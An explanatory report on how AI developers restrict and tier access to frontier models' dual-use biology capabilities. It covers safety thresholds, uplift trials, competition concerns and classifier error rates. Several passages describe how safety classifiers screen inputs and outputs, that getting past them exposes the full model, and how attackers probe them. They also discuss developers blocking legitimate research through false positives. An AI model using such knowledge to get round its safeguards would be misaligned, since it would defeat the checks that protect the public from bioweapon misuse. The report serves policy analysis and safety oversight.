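# Tiered access to the dual-use biology capabilities of frontier AI models: safety and competition

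## What is being restricted, and why is it disputed?

Tiered access means selling the same AI capability to different customers on different terms, depending on how much the seller trusts them with it. The sellers are frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train and sell the most capable general AI models. Their strongest models can help a scientist interpret genomic data, design a protein or plan an experiment, and some of that help could also be used to make a biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore block much professional biology and chemistry help for ordinary users. Their "trusted access" programmes offer that help to organisations that pass vetting, a check of the applicant's identity, purpose, security and oversight. Large pharmaceutical companies are among those admitted, so the safety measure has also raised a question about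 competition.

Any paying subscriber can use Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, but a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, often answers questions about virology instead. The switch is triggered by a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and flags those in a restricted category. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, says the restriction exists because the model's abilities in biology and chemistry are advanced enough that someone could misuse them to build dangerous bioweapons. The restriction is still broad. In August 2026, Anthropic lifted it for most questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework, but kept it for virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

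### Why biology resists a clean line

A capability is dual-use when it serves both beneficial and harmful ends, often through requests with the same content. Anthropic gives two medicines as examples. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the toxic components of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. In a controlled dose, that effect is roughly what the patient needs. In both cases the hazardous step was part of the medical work, so a filter that blocked only hazardous steps would have blocked the medicine too.

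Captopril owes as much to chemistry as to biology, and the restrictions cover both fields, although the developers mostly speak of "biology safeguards". Drug companies use toxicology, the study of how substances harm the body, to learn what dose a patient can tolerate. Drug synthesis, which means working out the reaction steps that produce a wanted molecule, draws on knowledge that applies equally to dangerous molecules. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) listed chemistry separately from biology among the queries that the first Fable model passed to a weaker one. In late August Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but its *Expanding our support for scientists* said that researchers in both fields would stay limited to its Opus-class models. OpenAI's specialised science model also covers chemistry, and *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind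 for life sciences research* (2026) lists chemical reaction mechanisms among the skills on which the company tested it.

Developers' safety policies group these hazards under CBRN, which stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The key measure is uplift, the extra ability a person gains from an AI model over what they could do with other available means. A model that only repeats a textbook provides no uplift, even on an alarming subject. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and that its capability assessments show the model could give a malicious actor significant uplift. This is Anthropic's judgement of its own product, but it is not obviously self-serving, because it obliged the company to withhold part of what it could sell.

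A better classifier would not remove the difficulty. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. Even careful reading cannot distinguish two identically worded requests, but knowing who is asking can, which is why companies use application forms. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for details of the organisation and its intended use so that the company can tell credible, well-governed users from those "without a legitimate scientific need".

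### Three layers of access

The result, at both companies, is a set of layers.

| Layer | What it includes | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Open to everyone | General models at full strength in most subjects; for restricted biology and chemistry, a weaker model (Anthropic) or standard safeguards (OpenAI) | Any customer |
| Open to vetted users | Anthropic's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards; OpenAI's mainline models for approved biology work, and its GPT-Rosalind models | Organisations that apply and pass |
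| Open to almost nobody | OpenAI's newest biology model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research; help associated with weaponisation | A limited set of approved organisations for the model; for weaponisation, not even vetted institutions |

Anthropic and OpenAI build the middle layer differently. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained at launch that the public's Fable and vetted customers' Mythos are the same underlying model, but Mythos has safeguards lifted in some areas. OpenAI offers a separate family of models for the life sciences. Its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a Discovery tier for everyday scientific work and a Research tier for frontier biology, and approval for Discovery does not carry over to Research.

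Vetted users still face some restrictions. Under its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI promises approved institutions more detailed answers in dual-use areas but continues to block output associated with weaponisation or other acute risks. Anthropic likewise describes its safeguards for verified scientists as more permissive, which implies that some restrictions remain.

Tiered access works only while the model stays on computers that its developer controls. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot restrict use to vetted people. The tiers therefore apply only to models whose parameters companies do not release, and their value for safety depends partly on how much more capable those models are than open-weight ones.

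### How the tiers came about

- **2025:** OpenAI sets up its special access programme for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company.
- **16 April 2026:** OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind for qualified enterprise customers in the United States, naming Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific among those it is working with.
- **9 June 2026:** Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 for the public, with almost all biology blocked. Mythos 5 goes to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.
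- **7 August 2026:** Anthropic retrains its classifier. In the company's tests, biology questions trigger the weaker model about 85% less often.
- **September 2026:** OpenAI opens GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide, and Anthropic introduces its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives vetted professionals access to Mythos.
- **9 November 2026:** Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites biomedical organisations to apply for Mythos through the recently expanded programme.

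OpenAI built a product for vetted scientists and expanded access over five months. Anthropic began selling a general model with its biology capabilities disabled, then worked on restoring them for biologists. By 27 August, eleven weeks after the model's launch, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in a life-sciences access programme that it was setting up with the US government. Because the government is involved, the tiers are not a purely private arrangement.

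### Two readings of the same practice

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that Fable 5, which Anthropic was promoting for drug discovery, would reroute questions on biological and chemical research to an earlier model. The competition argument goes further than this objection to rerouting.

Defenders of tiered access argue that if a model can give a would-be weapon maker abilities that person could not find elsewhere, its developer can sell it to everyone, sell it to no one, or vary access by buyer. Open sale risks a catastrophe that could not be undone. The US Intelligence Community's 2026 threat assessment, which Anthropic cites, judges that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, so there are real actors who might misuse such a model.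 Concern also extends beyond AI companies. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*, an international group of more than 100 scientists has called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data used to train AI systems.

Withholding the model from everyone also does harm, some of it to sick people. Tiered access lets medical researchers use a capability that is too dangerous to release generally. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* goes further, arguing that frontier AI should "meaningfully advantage" the people who prevent, detect and respond to biological threats, which equal access for everyone could not do. On this view, a drug company's trusted access does not come at the expense of a company still waiting for it, because the realistic alternative was that neither would get the model.

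The second reading starts from that last step. Once some drug companies have the tool, those without it have to compete against firms that do. OpenAI, a private seller, decides who gets it. The company writes the criteria for its programme and judges the applications, and its terms for biology access let it suspend or end that access "in its sole discretion". A company choosing its customers does not ordinarily have to give reasons and defend them, as a public regulator would if it licensed some drug makers to use a superior research method and refused others.

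The seller may also have an interest in the outcome, because Anthropic decides which drug developers may use its best model and has become a drug developer itself. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes research partnerships with six organisations, from the pharmaceutical giant Bristol Myers Squibb to smaller biotechnology firms such as BigHat Biosciences. It also describes Anthropic's own drug discovery programmes, including some for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. The company has a wet lab, a laboratory for physical experiments, in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to a Reuters story that appears in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026). A spokesperson said the lab was not for drug discovery specifically. According to the same story, Anthropic aims to tackle diseases that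 it thinks the industry neglects, and if it keeps to those, it may seldom compete with its own customers.

Economists use three terms to describe what worries the critics. Market power is a seller's ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing so many customers that doing so becomes unprofitable. Vertical integration is one firm working at two stages of a supply chain, here selling the model and developing drugs with it. Foreclosure is weakening rivals by denying them an input or customer they need, or by making it more expensive to obtain. A developer with market power over the best research model, and drugs of its own to sell, could profit by keeping that model from competing drug companies. This is an incentive, but none of the events above shows a developer turning away a qualified applicant in order to hurt a rival. OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with each other for these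 customers, which limits what either can impose. Whether a proven case of foreclosure would be illegal is a separate question, with its own legal tests.

The stakes depend on how good the restricted tool is, and the early evidence is mixed. When OpenAI and the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics tested GPT-Rosalind on unpublished RNA sequences, the best of its ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at predicting what the sequences do. But Axios noted when the model launched in April that no fully AI-designed drug had yet made it through phase 3, the last and largest stage of clinical trials.

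Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a test of designing new proteins that bind to a chosen target, and that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. Fable 5.2, the version the public can buy, has no score of its own on that test. Mythos's lead over Opus is only 2.5 points, so a laboratory outside the programme may well lose more because of the safeguards than because it lacks the better model, though this is only one benchmark.

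The two readings can both be true, because the first is about whether access to this capability needs to be restricted at all, and the second is about who controls access and what they stand to gain. One of OpenAI's conditions affects both safety and competition. Approved organisations may build GPT-Rosalind into internal tools but not into products for outside customers. This keeps unvetted people from reaching the model through another company's app. It also keeps a small software company from building a research service on GPT-Rosalind and selling it to laboratories that OpenAI would like as customers, and it would do so even if nobody at OpenAI had considered competition.

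## How do developers decide that a biology capability is too risky for everyone?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind compare each new model with thresholds they wrote in advance. Each threshold describes what kind of help a model could give, and to what kind of person. If a company judges that a model has reached a threshold, the company's policy calls for safeguards. The table lists the chemical and biological thresholds from the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

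| Threshold | Capability that triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons ("CB-1") | Significant help for people with a basic technical background in making or obtaining, and using, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, constant testing of the safeguards, security against theft of the model |
| Anthropic, novel weapons ("CB-2") | Replacing the rare specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses; advice to policymakers on early detection |
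| OpenAI, "High" | Meaningful help for a novice in creating a known threat | Sufficient safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or doing the whole job without human intervention | Safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind, "CBRN uplift 1" | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds to expected harm on a severe scale | A written argument that the risk is acceptable, approved before general release |

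Anthropic's threshold for known weapons concerns people who might have an undergraduate science degree, while its threshold for novel weapons concerns a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The test for novel weapons is whether the model could stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred specialists worldwide in developing a weapon with effects at least comparable to those of Covid-19.

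Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on the baseline. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares the team's prospects with those in a world where the best AI models are those of 2023, and OpenAI's baseline for novices is the tools of 2021. A model can therefore cross a threshold even if a competitor's model, or a free one, already offers the same help. Whether restricting one more model lowers the total risk is a separate question. Anthropic allows itself to argue that a release adds little to the danger already posed by other companies' models. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to release, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve.

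Otherwise, management decides. At Anthropic, staff experts draft the risk assessment, and the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leadership, and a board committee oversees the process. Google DeepMind leaves the approval to an internal governance body.

Developers have sometimes applied safeguards before firmly establishing that a model needed them. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced heightened protections for Claude Opus 4 because the company could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not determined that it did. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause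 severe harm. Acting early is sensible when the harm could not be undone, but it means that a company can restrict a capability because it failed to disprove a danger.

### The kinds of evidence

The cheapest evidence comes from sets of questions that a computer can grade. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that these sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's in the documents the companies published with their models. An advantage of question sets is that outsiders can read sample questions and compare scores between companies and over time. Epoch AI found that the companies gave too little information about their other kinds of test for anyone to work out what a result meant.

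A model's raw score is hard to interpret without expert scores on the same questions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), cites the Virology Capabilities Test, which poses specialised laboratory troubleshooting problems. The leading model answered 43.8% correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering questions within their own areas of expertise.

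Comparisons with experts can also underestimate a model's abilities if the experts have more resources. In one Anthropic test, people and models analyse and design RNA sequences. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's published evidence, estimated that the human participants had between two and ten times the model's resources, based on the cost of their time and its computing. The model might have scored higher with a larger budget, so the result could understate what a determined user would get from it.

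Longer tasks are closer to real work because the model has to plan, run software and act on the results. In one such test, ABC-Bench, every AI agent the researchers tried beat the median human expert at tasks that included designing DNA fragments and automating laboratory work. The researchers then ran scripts written by o4-mini-high, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on a liquid-handling robot, which assembled DNA with the expected sequence in three experiments. Chan and colleagues also note that tools can make a system more capable than the bare model, so a developer that tests only the bare model may miss part of the risk.

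Unlike these tests, a controlled trial involves people trying to do something they could not do before. Researchers give one group the model, withhold it from another and compare what the two groups achieve. Early trials found little effect. OpenAI's study of GPT-4 with 100 participants found at most a mild effect that was not statistically significant, and a RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a model. In a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based tasks, however, novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

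### The trial with 153 novices

All of those trials took place at a desk. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much they could help a novice without that filtering.

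For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and is common in gene therapy. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered beforehand, was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

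Four of the 77 people with AI managed it (5.2%), and five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

This result is weak evidence that the models did not double a novice's odds of success. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models that cut a novice's chance of success to about a quarter and also with models that multiply it by about two and a half. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but far fewer people succeeded in both groups. They calculated that a trial with so few successes had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

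The finer measures suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others (P = 0.059), and the AI group did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also broke the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. In an analysis they added afterwards, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore gives some reason to doubt a very large effect on novices, at least with the models of that summer.

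The participants' conversations with the models help explain why the effect was not larger. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video can show what a healthy cell culture looks like and how to handle it.

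The artificial laboratory setting also made the work easier than making a real weapon would be. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials, which a weapon maker would have to obtain, and nobody had to join the separate tasks into one project. But eight weeks is a short time for a motivated group, and the researchers warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

### What Anthropic concluded about its stronger models

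The models in that trial are now several generations old. In June 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a document describing a model's tests and risks, with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic treated the model as having reached the known-weapons threshold but not the novel-weapons one. It called the second judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models, and added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic reached the same two conclusions for Mythos 5.1 and held them "with some uncertainty".

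Anthropic rewrote the novel-weapons threshold two weeks before Mythos 5 came out. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) says the change was meant to better track "the threat model of concern". Nothing in the public record suggests that the company changed the threshold to suit the model. But because Anthropic wrote the threshold, revised it and judged its own model against it shortly afterwards, it cannot expect outsiders to take the result on trust.

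The thresholds can also establish that safeguards are necessary while leaving the company to decide how much biology to block, including how much ordinary research. In May 2025 the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 covered a narrow range of harmful information. Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, launched thirteen months later with almost all biology blocked. Anthropic had not found that either model reached the higher threshold in force at the time, but it had changed its view of how strong its model was and what a well-resourced attacker could do with it. The wider blocking looks closer to what the policy prescribes for novel weapons, where protections have to cover more uses.

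Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, assesses the company's models together. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic was acting as if its models had crossed the known-weapons threshold but not the novel-weapons one. It rated both risks as low, with substantial uncertainty about novel weapons. Models with dangerous capabilities can still receive a low rating, because Anthropic's policy is to rate the risk that remains after safeguards. The rating therefore depends on how well the safeguards work, and the *Risk Report* disclosed a large gap in them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the biology classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations with the models from May 2025 until April 2026.

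In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold either. Part of the evidence was an exercise with 16 participants in each of two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results from the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within the 16-hour limit without the model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at literature review and computation, but it cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

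The time savings are opinions about what would have happened without the model, and the trial by Hong and colleagues is a reason to be cautious about such opinions. During the trial, people without AI grew more confident that it would have helped them, while people with AI grew less confident that it was helping.

The feasibility scores support Anthropic's conclusion better, since a model that leaves a team with an unworkable plan has not replaced a world-class specialist. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what score would have changed it, and he doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 also thought Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but they disliked that it relied on possibly fewer than ten experts in all, three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons.

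OpenAI wrote in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (June 2026) that its evaluations show advanced models can meaningfully assist work in biology. This finding is weaker than OpenAI's High threshold requires, because helping a working biologist does not establish that a novice could use the same model to create a threat.

### From an expert's score to dangerous uplift

A model that outscores virologists makes its users as dangerous as virologists only if they know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. They must also have been held back by a lack of knowledge, rather than a lack of practical skill or materials, and the same help must not be available elsewhere.

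The argument often fails at the start when applied to novices. Hong and colleagues suggest that people without background knowledge cannot tell when an answer is wrong or incomplete, so an expert-level model does not give them expert-level results. A lack of physical skill is another obstacle, and probably explains much of the gap between the fourfold gain on computer tasks and the unclear result in the laboratory. However, those two studies used different tasks and are not directly comparable.

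Some researchers doubt that these obstacles are large. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, use examples of models' guidance to argue that models can already lead a motivated user towards a biological weapon. Chan and colleagues cite the related argument that hands-on skill is less of a barrier than people suppose. The novices' results give this view some support, since more than half of the group without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. Laboratory robots could lower the barrier further. Still, examples of good guidance don't show that a user could carry it out in a laboratory, and Hong's participants had models that could already write a great deal.

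Most of what held the novices back would not hold back a group of recent PhDs, who can frame a precise question, discard a bad answer and do the bench work. Poor scientific judgement seems to have limited what Mythos 5.2 could do for such teams, and developers are working to improve that judgement for ordinary reasons. A high score is therefore more worrying when the user is already competent. Unfortunately, the best public trial is of novices, and the public evidence on competent teams comes from small exercises that the model's seller ran itself.

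### What outsiders can check

Anthropic publishes the wording of its thresholds, its conclusions and many of its scores. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, has separate sections on expert testing, two uplift trials and automated tests. But outsiders cannot rerun the trials or inspect the full submissions, and they have no score fixed in advance to check the company's conclusion against. They probably would not have learned about the contractors' conversations if the company had not disclosed them.

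Anthropic's policy permits it to cut material from public risk reports for legal reasons, to protect intellectual property or privacy, or for public safety. The company promises to say when it has cut something, to try to explain briefly why, and to show the complete report to at least 200 employees. Those employees can object, and the policy protects them from retaliation if they report a breach of it, but they work for the company whose judgement they would be questioning.

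The company making these judgements has interests on both sides. Finding a model dangerous reduces sales but also advertises how strong the model is, while finding that it falls short of the higher threshold spares the company from meeting a stricter standard. These interests don't show which way the judgements are biased, if at all, but they are a good reason to have somebody else check them.

Developers reply that full publication could itself do harm. A detailed account of where a model helped and failed would show an attacker which parts of a project to hand to it. In 2025 Anthropic withheld the specific threats it had prioritised, to avoid encouraging attempts. OpenAI says it will share high-level findings and methods where doing so creates no "information hazards", meaning knowledge that is dangerous to spread.

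This reply is convincing for protocols, transcripts and particular weak points. But the critics also want details that would be of little use to a weapon maker, such as how many experts took part, what resources a model had, or what score would have led to a different decision. Hong and colleagues published their design, success rates and statistical limits after an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts had assessed the risks of publication. The board was not wholly independent, because two of the trial's funders had seats on it, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Even so, the trial is an example of how to publish such evidence with care.

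An outside reviewer can read the material that has to stay secret in confidence and publish a conclusion. Anthropic has allowed this for other risks. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on an earlier review, for which METR, an independent evaluator, saw five passages missing from the public version of a report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. But the outside reviewers found no sign that a third party had tested Mythos 5.1 for chemical and biological risks, or verified the company's claims about them, before release. They called this "highly concerning" and said every major model should get a check like the report that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote on a recent Anthropic risk report.

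Anthropic's policy already includes most of what an external review would need. Reviewers with no financial interest in the company would read a nearly unredacted report and say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. But Anthropic requires this review only for a heavily redacted report on models that can automate AI research. A model could therefore cross the novel-weapons threshold without an external review, unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust asked for one.

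## What happens when a restricted biology question is asked?

A vaccine researcher might ask Claude Fable which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) uses this as an example of a question that could be harmless or harmful depending on who asks. Someone who wanted a virus to escape the immune system would also have a reason to ask it.

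Anthropic's classifier checks the request before Fable answers. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the check covers everything the model reads, including attached files, web search results and stored memory. The researcher could therefore set off the classifier by asking for help wording an email if a virology paper is attached to the conversation. The classifier also checks the model's output for harmful material, so it can block an answer partway through.

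### The rules and the safety margin

Anthropic writes rules for what the classifier should allow and block, and calls them the classifier's "constitution". It then prepares training examples based on the rules and trains the classifier on them, so a change to the rules takes effect only after retraining.

Anthropic places biology requests on a spectrum from clearly benign to clearly harmful, with dual-use research in between. It wants the classifier to block the dual-use and harmful requests. Because the classifier cannot place every request correctly, it also blocks a safety margin of requests on the benign side, which Anthropic considers very likely harmless. A wider margin catches more dangerous requests that look innocent, but it also blocks more harmless ones (false positives).

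Anthropic defines "false positive" inconsistently. Its August announcement about biology applied the term to low-risk requests inside the margin. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, in a passage about cybersecurity, uses the term only for uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", and mentions the margin separately. Under this narrower definition, a company could lower its false-positive rate by declaring a wider margin, even though the same researchers would still be blocked.

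### Allowed, passed to a weaker model, or refused

Fable answers the question unless the classifier flags it, in which case the result depends on how the researcher is using the model.

In Anthropic's own apps, the question usually triggers a fallback, in which Claude Opus 5 answers instead. The researcher sees a notice, and a label shows which model wrote the answer. Opus then handles the rest of the conversation unless the researcher switches back, which may set off the classifier again because the original question is still in the conversation. If the researcher has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead.

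Companies that build Fable into their own software have to set up the fallback themselves. Otherwise, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, their software receives a refusal that identifies which classifier declined the request. At launch, Anthropic did not charge for requests refused before the model had written anything. By September it was charging for them in biology "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". The charge makes it more expensive to probe the classifier thousands of times, but legitimate researchers pay it too.

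Opus has its own safeguards and may also refuse. Anthropic says Opus should give a helpful answer to most legitimate requests that Fable blocks. That is plausible for a question about blood tests, but less so for one about virology, as the independent test results below suggest.

### One model under two names

A vetted researcher can put the same question to Claude Mythos, which has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as Fable. Because only the safeguards differ, Anthropic can loosen them one subject at a time. When Mythos 5 came out, Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for cyberdefenders and planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for selected biologists. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a later arrangement in which life scientists get safeguards designed for professional research, while all the other safeguards stay in place.

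The current versions, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, cost the same. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific tasks carried out on a computer. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened, so it is a rough measure of how much they reduce performance on general scientific work. The average loss is small because most of science is not restricted, but a virologist may encounter the safeguards constantly.

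This arrangement lets Anthropic admit a new customer, or change what the public can ask, without training another large model. But the public's model still has the restricted abilities, and the classifiers are the main barrier to using them. Someone who gets past the classifiers has access to the full capabilities of Mythos.

By contrast, a scientist whom OpenAI has approved for GPT-Rosalind uses a different model from the public's. In principle, separate models can be safer. Wybitul points out that if a developer keeps certain knowledge out of a model, no prompt can extract it, although maintaining dozens of variants for different users would be impractical. But selling a specialist model does not remove biology from OpenAI's general models, which still carry safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges that these safeguards can cause "high friction for some researchers", and it loosens them for approved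 institutions.

### The update of August 2026

Anthropic blocked almost all biology when it launched Fable 5 because it was no longer certain that its earlier, narrower classifiers were enough. One reason was a test on adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use to carry genes into cells. Anthropic's Mythos-class models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. They beat specialised protein models, even though Anthropic had not trained them for this task. Anthropic warned that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

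Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable's release by weeks or months, so it released the model early and accepted many false positives. At launch, it reported that its safeguards across all subjects affected fewer than 5% of sessions. This average includes programmers and lawyers who never ask about biology, so it is a poor measure of how often biologists were blocked. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported user complaints that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that sessions stopped mid-task.

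For the 7 August update, Anthropic's staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. These changes cut biology-related fallbacks by 85%, although virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Health professionals could also get more help with clinical tasks. Customers using Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer for the update.

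In August, Anthropic described the 85% as a fall in biology-related fallbacks generally. In September, it wrote that the safeguards fired 85% less often for *benign* requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the September description is accurate, a professional biologist might have noticed almost no improvement, because questions about life-science research and development still went to Opus. Anthropic did not publish the number of fallbacks before the change, so outsiders cannot work out how many remain.

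The 85% drop in fallbacks does not measure how often the classifier misses harmful requests, which matters most for safety. A developer could achieve the same drop by switching the classifier off for most users. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but it did not report in its announcement how often the classifier failed to do so.

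### An illustrative calculation

A made-up example shows why we can learn so little about missed requests from the number of fallbacks. Imagine 1,000,000 requests, of which 8,500 (0.85%) concern pathogens. That share is Wybitul's estimate from a million anonymised conversations on Claude's free and Pro plans; the other numbers are invented. Ten of the 8,500 requests are malicious. The classifier catches 95% of those ten, wrongly flags 10% of the other pathogen requests and flags none of the requests on other topics.

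| Type of request | Number | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, about pathogens | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Legitimate, about pathogens | 8,490 | 849 | 7,641 |
| Everything else | 991,500 | 0 | 991,500 |

The classifier blocks about 859 requests, and only about 1% of them are malicious. It performs well on both kinds of request, but legitimate requests outnumber malicious ones by 849 to one, so even a modest error rate on legitimate requests produces far more false positives than correct blocks. If the developer cut the false positives by 85%, the classifier would still block about 127 legitimate requests, and malicious ones would make up only 7% of blocked requests.

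Suppose the original classifier gets worse and catches only half of the malicious requests. Total blocks fall from about 859 to 854. Anyone watching only the number of fallbacks would probably miss the change, even though ten times as many malicious requests now get through. To measure missed requests, the developer has to test the classifier on requests already known to be harmful.

The classifier can still be worthwhile with a hit rate of 1%, because most of the people it blocks get a weaker answer or lose some time, while a single success by a weapon maker could kill a great many people. But few malicious requests would lead to a working weapon, so blocking 9.5 of them would prevent far fewer than 9.5 attacks. The example also counts requests rather than people. An attacker who is blocked once can try again, but repeated attempts leave a pattern. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention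 period for Mythos-class traffic at launch, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

### What an independent test found

In July 2026 researchers at SecureBio published a test of both kinds of error. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models from ten developers on 542 prompts. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the prompts by hand, and each prompt went through three rounds of expert review. The researchers sorted the prompts into three sets, each with its own recommendation about access.

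| Set | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | The narrowest and most dangerous topics, such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens | Nobody, apart from specially vetted safety testers |
| Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) | 149 | Research methods open to misuse, such as general virus engineering | Verified researchers with institutional oversight |
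| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including basic questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

The researchers gave each model each prompt ten times and counted a refusal as correct on the two restricted sets. Across both sets, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused most often, at 96.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 least often, at 5.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5 refused 73.4%. The best open-weight model, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B, refused 47.1%.

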